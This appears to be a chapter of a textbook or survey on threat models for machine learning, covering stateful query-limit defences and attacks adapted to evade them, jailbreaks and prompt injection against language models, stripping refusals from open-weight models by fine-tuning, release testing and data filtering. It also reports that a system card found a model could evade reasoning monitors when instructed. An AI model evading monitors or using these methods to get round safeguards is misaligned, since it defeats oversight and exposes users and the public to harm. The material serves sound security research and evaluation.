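Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed the first such defence against adversarial examples. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The system averages the distance between a new query and the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account, and bans the account if the average is too small. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that this assumes the service can link queries to identifiable people who rarely work together. Feng and colleagues got past the defence with ordinary attacks by moving to a new account after each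 ban. Square Attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average of two accounts, and HopSkipJump succeeded every time with 21.

*Blacklight* (2020) keeps a single store of query fingerprints for all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rounds the pixel values, which removes very small changes, and cuts the image into segments. It then hashes each segment into a short fingerprint that changes completely if any rounded value in the segment changes, and keeps 50 of these fingerprints. If about half of them match those of an earlier query, the service refuses to answer. *Blacklight* considers attackers who know everything about the system except the salt, a set of random values that goes into the hashes and changes whenever the store resets.

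Feng and colleagues ran standard attacks against Blacklight, and none succeeded. Rotating, shifting and zooming each query to disguise it rarely helped, because changes large enough to avoid detection also ruined the attack's search. An attacker could wait for Blacklight to reset its record of past queries, but its designers estimated that with daily resets even the fastest successful attack would take about three years.

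### Attacks adapted to stateful detection

Feng and colleagues then designed a method that lets an attacker learn from the rejections. A rejected query was too similar to an earlier one, so the attacker can use rejections to work out how different the queries need to be. They called the method OARS, for Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling, and applied it to six existing attacks.

An attack may estimate the gradient by adding random noise of size $\sigma$ to an image. Smaller noise gives a better estimate but causes more rejections. The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest $\sigma$ with a tolerable rejection rate, sending a batch of queries at each value and counting the rejections. They then run the attack with that value and replace any rejected query with a new random one. They adjust the length of each step and the precision of each boundary search in the same way.

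| Classifier and defence | Attack | Success before | Success with OARS | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | NES | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | Square Attack | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | NES | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | HopSkipJump | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Industrial malware, IIoT-SDA | HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 985 |

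Each success rate comes from 100 inputs. For every combination of dataset and rejection-based defence, at least one of the six adapted attacks reached 99%. The malware result is less conclusive than it looks, because the altered programs may no longer run. IIoT-SDA, a stateful defence for industrial devices, treats a program as a grid of byte values, and the attack changed those values within a numerical limit.

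Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold, but every adapted attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The false positive rate also rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million queries a day, that means rejecting about 9,000 legitimate queries instead of 2,000. They also combined Blacklight with another detector, but the adapted Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time. They considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, so that attackers couldn't tell when the system had caught them, but then someone who submitted the same image twice might get a wrong answer.

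The defences did slow attacks. Feng and colleagues put the cost of the extra queries at $1 to $18, which would deter hardly anyone. Under a quota of 500 queries a day, though, the HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet would take 55 days, while the NES attack on CIFAR-10 would take only three.

Defences and attacks have both improved since then. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, build a graph of how each query relates to earlier ones and report better results than existing defences against both ordinary and adapted attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack whose queries are random enough that their fingerprints don't match. Blacklight never detected this attack, although it detected nearly all the rival attacks every time.

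*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a check on the order of the model's answers. An attacker chooses each query according to the last answer, so the scores in an attack depend on one another over time. A security camera also sends many similar frames, but it doesn't choose them this way. The system first groups similar queries, using secret random values to make the comparison harder to fool, and then looks for this dependence. In the designers' own tests, it caught up to 100% of attacks, including ones that used OARS, and raised false alarms on at most 6% of innocent sequences, compared with 42% for an existing detector.

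Even a 6% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the service gets about 60 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to closer inspection, but not if it leads to a ban. OARS was built to evade similarity checks, so a fairer test would use an attack designed to hide the dependence between answers as well.

### When failed queries cost more than successful ones

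Query attacks usually compete on the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for many security systems. A social network hardly notices an ordinary holiday photograph, but an image that its filter flags as pornographic may count towards a ban. They propose measuring an attack by

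$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the system flags, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. At least half the queries in every existing attack they tested were flagged.

An attacker can reduce this share by searching differently. Suppose they have an altered image that passes the filter and want to move it as close as possible to the original, which the filter flags. They divide the line between the two images into 1,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Walking from the passing image one step at a time produces only one flagged query but may take 1,000 queries. As a compromise, the attacker can walk in strides of about 32 steps until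 a query is flagged, then go back one stride and take single steps. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same solution, which is to find the highest floor an egg can be dropped from without breaking, while breaking as few eggs as possible.

Walking changes which attack looks best. OPT is an older label-only attack that spends nearly all its queries measuring distances to the boundary, so it benefits greatly from this kind of search. These are median counts for attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with the figure for 1.7 million worked out from the reported increase in unflagged queries:

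| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT with binary search | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| OPT with step-by-step search | About 1.7 million | 686 |

HopSkipJump makes far fewer queries in total, but the modified OPT has fewer queries flagged. On these figures, OPT is the better attack overall only if a flagged query is over 6,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one. From the published rules of Facebook and X, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate the true ratio at between 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could be better.

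The advantage was clearer for RayS, the fast label-only attack from the previous section. In a test with 200 images on a commercial detector of sexual images, the ordinary version needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The modified version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If the detector had followed Meta's policy of restricting an account after seven violations, the modified attack would have used about 12 accounts instead of 25. A defender who compared the two by total queries would have tested against the ordinary version, which is the weaker attack under that policy.

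Unflagged queries can also use up an attacker's accounts. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) work through an attack on X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, they assume, suspends an account after ten violations. A standard attack would lose its account after about 20 posts. A modified HopSkipJump might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, but the unflagged ones would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account whenever they reached the daily limit.

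Their own attack weighs flagged queries against ordinary ones. If a flagged query counts $c$ times as much as an ordinary one, the attacker tests a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way into the remaining interval, measured from the passing end. With $c=1$ this is binary search, and with $c=9$ the attacker tests a tenth of the way in. As $c$ grows, the steps get smaller and the search approaches a gradual walk from the passing end. Together with a similar change to how the attack estimates gradients, this improved on earlier attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

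Banning after flagged inputs can therefore be a real obstacle, even though attackers can reduce its effect. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are still plenty to alert a defender, who can then block the attacker or have a person investigate. This is plausible when the queries come from one account, but harder for a defender to rely on when they come from 12 accounts that look unrelated. A transfer attack can avoid the problem, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, but it succeeds less often.

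### A limit on a device the attacker holds

A query limit can hold even when the attacker has the device, as with a stolen phone that uses face unlock. Debenedetti and colleagues mention phone authentication as a possible target for label-only attacks. But Apple allows only five failed matches for Face ID, far fewer than the 79 flagged queries that the modified RayS attack needed on the commercial detector.

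Suppose a thief makes masks that each have a 1% chance of unlocking the phone, independently of the others. Five attempts give a success rate of about 5%, while 300 attempts would give about 95%. The model is equally easy to fool in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the limit on attempts.

The limit works only if the thief can't change the count of failed attempts. If an app kept the count in an ordinary file, an attacker who controlled the phone could reset it to zero. The limit also depends on a fallback. The owner can type a passcode after five failures, so a strict limit causes little inconvenience. But an antivirus program can't stop scanning after finding five malicious files, and a customer who downloads an infected archive may easily have more than five.

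The phone's limit of five attempts restricts only queries to one owner's face data. A thief could still study the recognition system by practising at home, like Goodfellow's intruder with the patterned glasses, on a phone of the same model with another person's face enrolled. Five attempts would be enough if what worked on the practice phone also worked on the stolen one.

### Stating the limit precisely

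A defender can make "a few failed attempts" a testable assumption by giving the number. Online services need a longer description. For example, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* describes attackers who copy language models, rather than those who evade classifiers, by a triple $(Q, D, P)$: a query budget, a data budget of distinct prompts, and an interface profile. The profile lists what the attacker can send, what processing the provider applies, and what comes back.

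$Q$ and $D$ are separate because an attacker with more queries than prompts can send the same prompt several times, while one with fewer has to choose which prompts to send. $Q$ depends on the attacker's money, the provider's limits and the attacker's ability to get around them. A vendor that sets $Q$ to the quota for one account assumes that the attacker can't open another account.

The researchers applied the framework to a defence that alters a model's answers so that imitations trained on them perform worse. In the original evaluation, the attacker submitted each of 5,231 maths problems once and trained on the raw answers. Deleting repetitive passages from those answers before training made the imitation significantly more accurate. This took no extra queries, so an attacker limited to the same number of queries could do better than the original evaluation showed.

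The same format works for evasion if $D$ counts the malicious programs the attacker starts with. It also needs a time period and, where the service punishes flagged inputs, a separate budget for them. For the metered malware service, a vendor might assume an attacker who

- controls up to five accounts, each with 500 queries a day, for the 90 days between model updates, so that $Q = 225{,}000$;
- has as many malicious programs as they like;
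- can upload any file and sees only "malicious" or "harmless";
- can train surrogates and prepare files on their own computers without limit.

The quota allows even one account 45,000 queries in 90 days, more than any of the adapted attacks in the table above needed on average. Most of those attacks were on images, and malware may be harder to alter, but a vendor would need evidence of that before treating 45,000 queries as a meaningful limit.

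### When a query limit belongs in the threat model

A defender can reasonably assume a query limit if the attacker can't tamper with its enforcement or bypass it with a transfer attack, and if it covers all the accounts one attacker might use. The limit also has to be lower than the number of queries that known attacks need, including attacks that start from a surrogate model.

The metered malware-detection service meets the enforcement condition because the vendor's server counts the queries. The server also receives a copy of every file the attacker tries, so the vendor may notice the search.

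Counting queries across accounts is harder. A malware author who ignores the rule against multiple accounts could open 20 and make 10,000 queries a day. A shared store of fingerprints could link the accounts, though OARS and its successors show how an attacker might avoid a match. Banning accounts for flagged files would hurt honest customers, who use the service because they have suspicious files. The commercial image detector had the same difficulty, and charged the same for flagged and unflagged queries. Checking identities and limiting each verified business would be more promising, but would turn away anonymous users.

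The example vendor clearly fails the transfer condition. It trained one model for all three deployments, so a malware author can buy the home product, search on it privately for a file that evades detection, and upload that file to the metered service at most once. Lowering the quota from 500 a day to five would make no difference to this attacker.

The vendor could train a separate model for the metered service and never ship it. That would help only if files that fool the shipped model usually fail against the metered one. If 35% of those files still worked, as with the retrained Magika, an attacker would need about three attempts on average. The vendor would have to measure this by attacking the metered model with surrogates first, then using the full query budget on the files that failed. Until it has done so and can restrict attackers to a known number of accounts, it should assume attackers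 have unlimited queries.

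## Hosted and downloadable language models

A malware detector gives one of two answers, and an expert can check whether it is right. A language model, such as the ones behind the chatbot ChatGPT, responds to text with text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Many companies connect them to email, web browsers and other software so that the models can act for users.

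A hosted model, like the metered detector, runs on the provider's servers, and customers send it text over the internet. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. Access to the weights matters more for a language model than it did for the detector, because an attacker may want to change the weights as well as read them.

### Any text, and no agreed measure of success

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, describes how the threat model widened. In the standard image problem, the attacker could make only small changes to a given image and succeeded if the model mislabeled it. For language models, researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text, so a developer who promises that a model will never give harmful help is making a claim about worst-case risk.

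It is also hard to tell when an attack on a language model has succeeded. Someone without expertise may not know whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge the answers, but many such judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. A defence could also use the same judge to filter its own output, and would then get a perfect score however poorly it works. Harmful output shouldn't count as a success if the model is only repeating dangerous text the user supplied, because the user has learned nothing. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so researchers also have to measure how useful a defended model still is, which is hard because people use it for so many things.

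Earlier work on image classifiers assumed that the strongest attackers could read the weights but not change them. An attacker who could retrain the classifier could trivially ruin its accuracy, and the damage would be limited to their own copy. But someone who wants forbidden help from a language model can get it from their own copy, so they have a reason to modify it. They also don't have to get an input into somebody else's device, the step that made many attacks on phone apps difficult.

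Rando and colleagues report an opposing view, that the new problem may be simpler in one respect. A classifier must be able to give every label in the right context, whereas a developer can try to prevent a particular behaviour in all contexts. This is plausible for a few narrow topics but less convincing for hacking, where defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

### Users and third parties

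Language models face two kinds of adversary. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer wants to withhold. In a prompt injection, somebody else plants instructions in material the system will read, hoping the system will follow them instead of the user's. Nasr and colleagues draw this distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Jailbreaks usually aim at content that could harm the public, while prompt injections usually harm the person using the system, for example by sending their private files to a stranger.

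| | User who wants forbidden help | Third party who plants instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What they control | Everything a customer can type or upload | A web page, email or document that the system may read |
| What they see | Every reply | Often nothing, unless the system contacts them |
| Whether a ban stops them | Yes, until they open another account | No, because the account involved belongs to the victim |

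The third party has much less access, but can partly make up for this by opening an account with the same product and testing attacks there, as a malware author tests malware on a home copy of the detector. The planted text can then reach every customer whose system reads the page.

A user who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. A third party can study the model in private and test planted text without limit, but can't change the copy that the victim runs unless the victim downloads a version the third party has already modified. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass between many people, any of whom could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

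Defences against both adversaries have a poor record, and Nasr and colleagues broke 12 of them in October 2025. The researchers gave their attackers generous computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computation it took to break. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours lacks the protection of a good cipher, which takes more computation to break than anyone can buy. Such a defence may still help a hosted provider that uses the day to notice the attacker and respond.

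### What a hosted provider keeps

The provider of a hosted model receives every input, unlike the vendor of a shipped detector. It can check inputs and outputs with separate filters, identify its customers, ban those who break the rules, and change the model at any time. Developers can also supply filters with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off.

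The provider of a hosted model can also undo a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues, and their copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the file.

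OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company combines these controls for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model refuses harmful requests for hacking help, and separate classifiers look for abuse while it runs. Further checks after conversations end can reveal patterns that no single request would show. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be high-risk. A team is on call around the clock to deal with newly reported jailbreaks, and OpenAI retests old ones to make sure they still fail. Retesting addresses one of the conditions in Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee for repeated repair, that no later update undoes an earlier fix.

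OpenAI expects these controls to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including defensive security work and some tasks unrelated to security. Fast repair makes independent testing harder. Rando and colleagues complain that providers update their models without announcing it, so researchers can't be sure which version they tested or whether anyone can repeat the result.

Monitoring can also fail. One of OpenAI's methods is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI had not seen a general tendency to do this in ordinary use, but an adversary could try giving the model similar instructions.

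A provider's controls over a hosted model depend on the weights staying on its servers. Someone who stole the weights would have the same access as someone who downloads an open-weight model, with no filters, logs or bans. For this reason, OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of Astra and tightened access to them inside the company.

### Giving a dangerous capability to a few people

A provider can also give different customers different access to one model. OpenAI did this with Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level to mean that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test by OpenAI's experts, Astra built a complete attack on a hardened web browser that let it run commands on the computer running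 the browser.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first. More defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version with stricter safeguards.

For the most dangerous uses, this changes the threat model from anyone with an account to a short list of known testers, people who might steal a tester's login, and ordinary users who might get round the safeguards. Ordinary users are still the largest group. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account checks have to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

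Staged access is easier to defend than a full release because the provider can learn from each stage and return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. The provider also faces commercial pressure to widen access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and those customers will want the capabilities the testers have. Each new organisation given access adds accounts that an attacker could steal.

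### How developers and evaluators describe the attacker

A refusal rate means little without the attacker's access and budget, and the Astra system card states these differently from test to test.

One jailbreak test uses a fixed set of hostile prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier models. Half come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, to check that the model had learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks. A second test uses attackers that adjust their prompts after each reply, over several turns. OpenAI gives these attackers a budget of $n$ attempts and counts the model as passing only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. Both tests run without the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the defence.

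OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of third-party prompt injection attempts in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but at the new rate, 1,000 independent attempts would still have about an 88% chance of at least one success. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker of the kind OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks.

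Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a more independent check, using 1,810 attacks from its public contests against a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the attacks weren't adapted to Astra, because they came from contests held by April, five months before its release. An attacker could also get far more than 15 attempts by publishing a web page that thousands of automated assistants read.

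Some evaluators get more access than any customer. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested versions of Astra with and without safeguards, including one trained not to refuse biology requests. The versions without safeguards show what an attacker could gain if every protection failed, and the protected versions help show how likely such a failure is. OpenAI had earlier given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, non-public tools and details of how its safeguards worked. Testing with this kind of inside knowledge follows Kerckhoffs's principle. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a second-hand summary, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes.

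The terms of an attack can be clearest in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one that OpenAI opened in April 2026 for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Applicants needed relevant experience and had three months to test the model, only in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to all five of its biology questions in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. Nobody would have to argue afterwards about whether an attack counted. But a real attacker could use a different prompt for each question, so an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that such an attacker would fail.

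### Why open weights mean the strongest attacker

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can query it without limit, like the owner of a shipped detector, and can also fine-tune it on data of their choice. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once someone shares such a model, others can use it without knowing how to do the fine-tuning themselves.

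Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the training runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can screen the data, change how the training works, or repair the model afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that these defences all need control over the fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on defences built in before release.

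Hossain and colleagues tested how well such built-in protection lasts. They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Each model had at most 8 billion weights, and five were versions of one model to which other researchers had added defences. The team scored the harmfulness of each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under its worst attack.

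A high score means that a developer can't count on refusals once the weights are public, though the model may still be unable to help anyone cause real harm, because a small model's convincing answers may be wrong. Research on defences against hostile fine-tuning has often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, each a small update to the weights. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

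Refusals can also disappear without anyone intending it. Hossain and colleagues describe companies that fine-tune a model on harmless data and then find it more willing to answer dangerous requests. A developer would therefore need protection that survives further training even if no user were malicious.

### Testing the worst case before release

If refusals won't last, a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to consider what it could do without them. Reports on earlier open-weight models mostly measured how often the released version refused. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that release tests should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious person could feasibly make to the model.

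*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than those most attackers have.

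Further training easily brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while largely preserving its abilities. The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

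In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, the two were about equal, and the modified model scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already available. In hacking, training on 264 practice challenges made little difference. Both the modified model and o3 failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless they got hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code on their own computer could make that many attempts, but would probably be deterred from doing so against a live system, where each failure might alert someone.

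OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risks, and published it. The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious, because the researchers did not give those models similar training, which made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. But the researchers may have underestimated an attacker, because they used simple tools and fairly small datasets, and did not try restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

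Wallace and colleagues acknowledged another weakness in comparing a new model with those already available. If each developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the test while the whole series reaches a dangerous level. They also warned that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer can therefore learn little from the gpt-oss result about whether a stronger model would be safe to publish in 2026.

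### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they filtered the training documents to leave little material on dangerous biology.

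Their full filter first searches each document for terms on a list. Documents with too few matches, more than 90% of the collection, stay in without going through the classifier. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with enough matches, including many harmless ones. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

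They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers related to biological threats. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Models with existing defences added after the main training lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, but it quickly undid one of the leading alternative defences.

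O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Wallace and colleagues had in mind a seven-figure budget, and even $1 million is roughly 10,000 times as much. An attacker who can run the first hundred steps can probably run thousands more. Good data may be harder to get than computing power. The collection of biology material and test questions that the researchers used had cost over $200,000 to create, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information.

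The filtered models could also understand a relevant paper and use it to answer if someone supplied it along with the question. Adding a second defence that disrupts the model's handling of such material helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. This failure may matter less than it first appears, because an attacker who has already found the right paper may not need much help from the model.

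Filtering training data does not always work. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology collections for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter matter, and that removing a whole scientific field protects a model better than removing a narrow topic. Filtering out rude or toxic text doesn't give lasting protection, perhaps because a model needs little new knowledge to produce such text. It is also unclear how a developer could remove knowledge of hacking without making the model useless for defending computers.

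Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make safeguards difficult to remove. They also recommend that developers offer partial access to a model before publishing its weights. Developers can then watch for unexpected uses, pay outsiders to attack the model and fix the problems they find. If the tests go badly, developers can still keep the model on their own servers, which is impossible after others have downloaded the weights.

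## Natural distribution shift as a separate concern

Many machine-learning errors involve no attacker. A model that did well in testing can begin to fail when a hospital buys a new scanner, snow covers a road sign, or people start using words that were not in a spam filter's training data. Such changes, which nobody makes in order to cause errors, are called natural distribution shifts.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a medical case based on research by DeGrave and colleagues. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, taking its healthy images from one public collection and its Covid images from another. The collections also differ in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to use these differences, so it does very well on test images from the same collections and worse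 on X-rays from elsewhere. The space above the shoulders is a spurious feature, meaning it correlates with the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it.

### Kinds of shift and their benchmarks

Researchers have built most tests of robustness to natural distribution shift around ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness.

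| Benchmark | What differs from the usual ImageNet test | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Very little; researchers collected a new test set to reproduce the original | Natural |
| ObjectNet | The object's pose and background, and the camera's viewpoint | Natural |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Frames from a video; the score can depend on the worst of several similar frames | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong | Natural |
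| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and sculptures | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | Natural |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage, at five levels of severity | Synthetic |
| SI-Score | The object's position, size and rotation | Synthetic |

The labels "synthetic" and "natural" describe how people made a test set, not whether anyone wanted the model to fail. Simulated fog counts as synthetic, even though nobody creates real fog to fool a classifier. ImageNet-A counts as natural, but its makers chose each photograph because a classifier had got it wrong.

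Which datasets count as distribution shifts is partly a matter of convention. Taori and colleagues used ImageNetV2 as one of their main examples in 2020, but *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) groups it with the ordinary ImageNet test set and treats ObjectNet, SI-Score, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as the shifts.

Deployed systems also tend to face several distribution shifts at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested combinations of shifts and found that large pre-trained models did well on controlled datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones. Spurious features hurt performance more than the other kinds of shift, even when several of those were combined.

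### Average error and worst-case error

We can measure a model's performance under a natural shift by estimating its ordinary risk on the new inputs. Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 labelled X-rays from a second hospital and the model gets 800 right. Its accuracy there is about 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. A larger sample doesn't help in the same way with adversarial risk, because it can't show that an attack has found the worst allowed inputs.

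Accuracy on the new inputs can still mislead when we compare models. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% on the usual test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate after the shift but has lost far more. They therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

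where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the usual test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy we would expect from an ordinary model with the same $\text{acc}_1$. If ordinary models that score 80% on the usual test tend to score 70% on the shifted one, a model that scores 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted test when a defence is added. A defence can have positive effective robustness and negative relative robustness when it makes the model less accurate on both the standard and shifted tests but reduces the gap between them.

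### The argument for separation

The case for treating natural shift separately from attacks can be set out in four steps.

1. Without an adversary, nobody searches for a model's rare failures or repeats them, so they occur only as often as chance brings them up.
2. The expected number of errors therefore depends on average error over the shifts that the system is likely to meet.
3. Robust training lowers error on the worst inputs in some allowed set, usually at a cost in computation and ordinary accuracy.
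4. A defender with no adversary may therefore pay for robust training and get nothing back, and would do better to prepare for the expected shifts.

Vandenburgh reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of knowledge. He argues that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its answers are correct. A high success rate isn't enough for this. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief, but many philosophers say it fails the safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false.

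How easily an error could have happened depends on where the model is used. Suppose a Covid detector also flags every patient with SARS, a related disease. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every 100 with Covid, about 1% of its positive results are wrong for this reason. In a hospital with 30 for every 100, about 23% are. The model is the same, but in the second hospital even a correct diagnosis is unsafe in Vandenburgh's sense, because the patient could easily have been one of those with SARS.

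He applies the same reasoning to attacks. A trickster could fool a zoo visitor by disguising a mule as a zebra, but ordinary visitors still know a zebra when they see one. Likewise, the possibility of an adversarial example doesn't stop users from knowing that a model is right, unless the model is used where attacks are likely enough. In that case, the defender can make the model robust or keep adversaries from reaching the system. For example, a hospital could control who can send images to its X-ray model.

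Vandenburgh makes an exception for systems whose inputs nobody can secure and whose attackers are likely to be sophisticated. His examples are face recognition and bot detection on social media. A malware detector that scans files from strangers has the same problem.

The weak point in his argument is the assumption that a defender can estimate the likelihood of an attack as they might estimate the chance of snow. Snow doesn't become more common because a car's camera handles it badly, but attackers may target a system because somebody has found a weakness in it. A hospital's accurate estimate could therefore become badly wrong within days. Blocking access avoids this problem if it works, but it doesn't address natural shift, since a well-guarded X-ray model can still fail on images from a new scanner.

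*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage under a mild shift may disappear when the same shift gets only slightly stronger. A developer who expects snow and tests road-sign classifiers in light snow can't assume that the best model there will also be best in heavy snow.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

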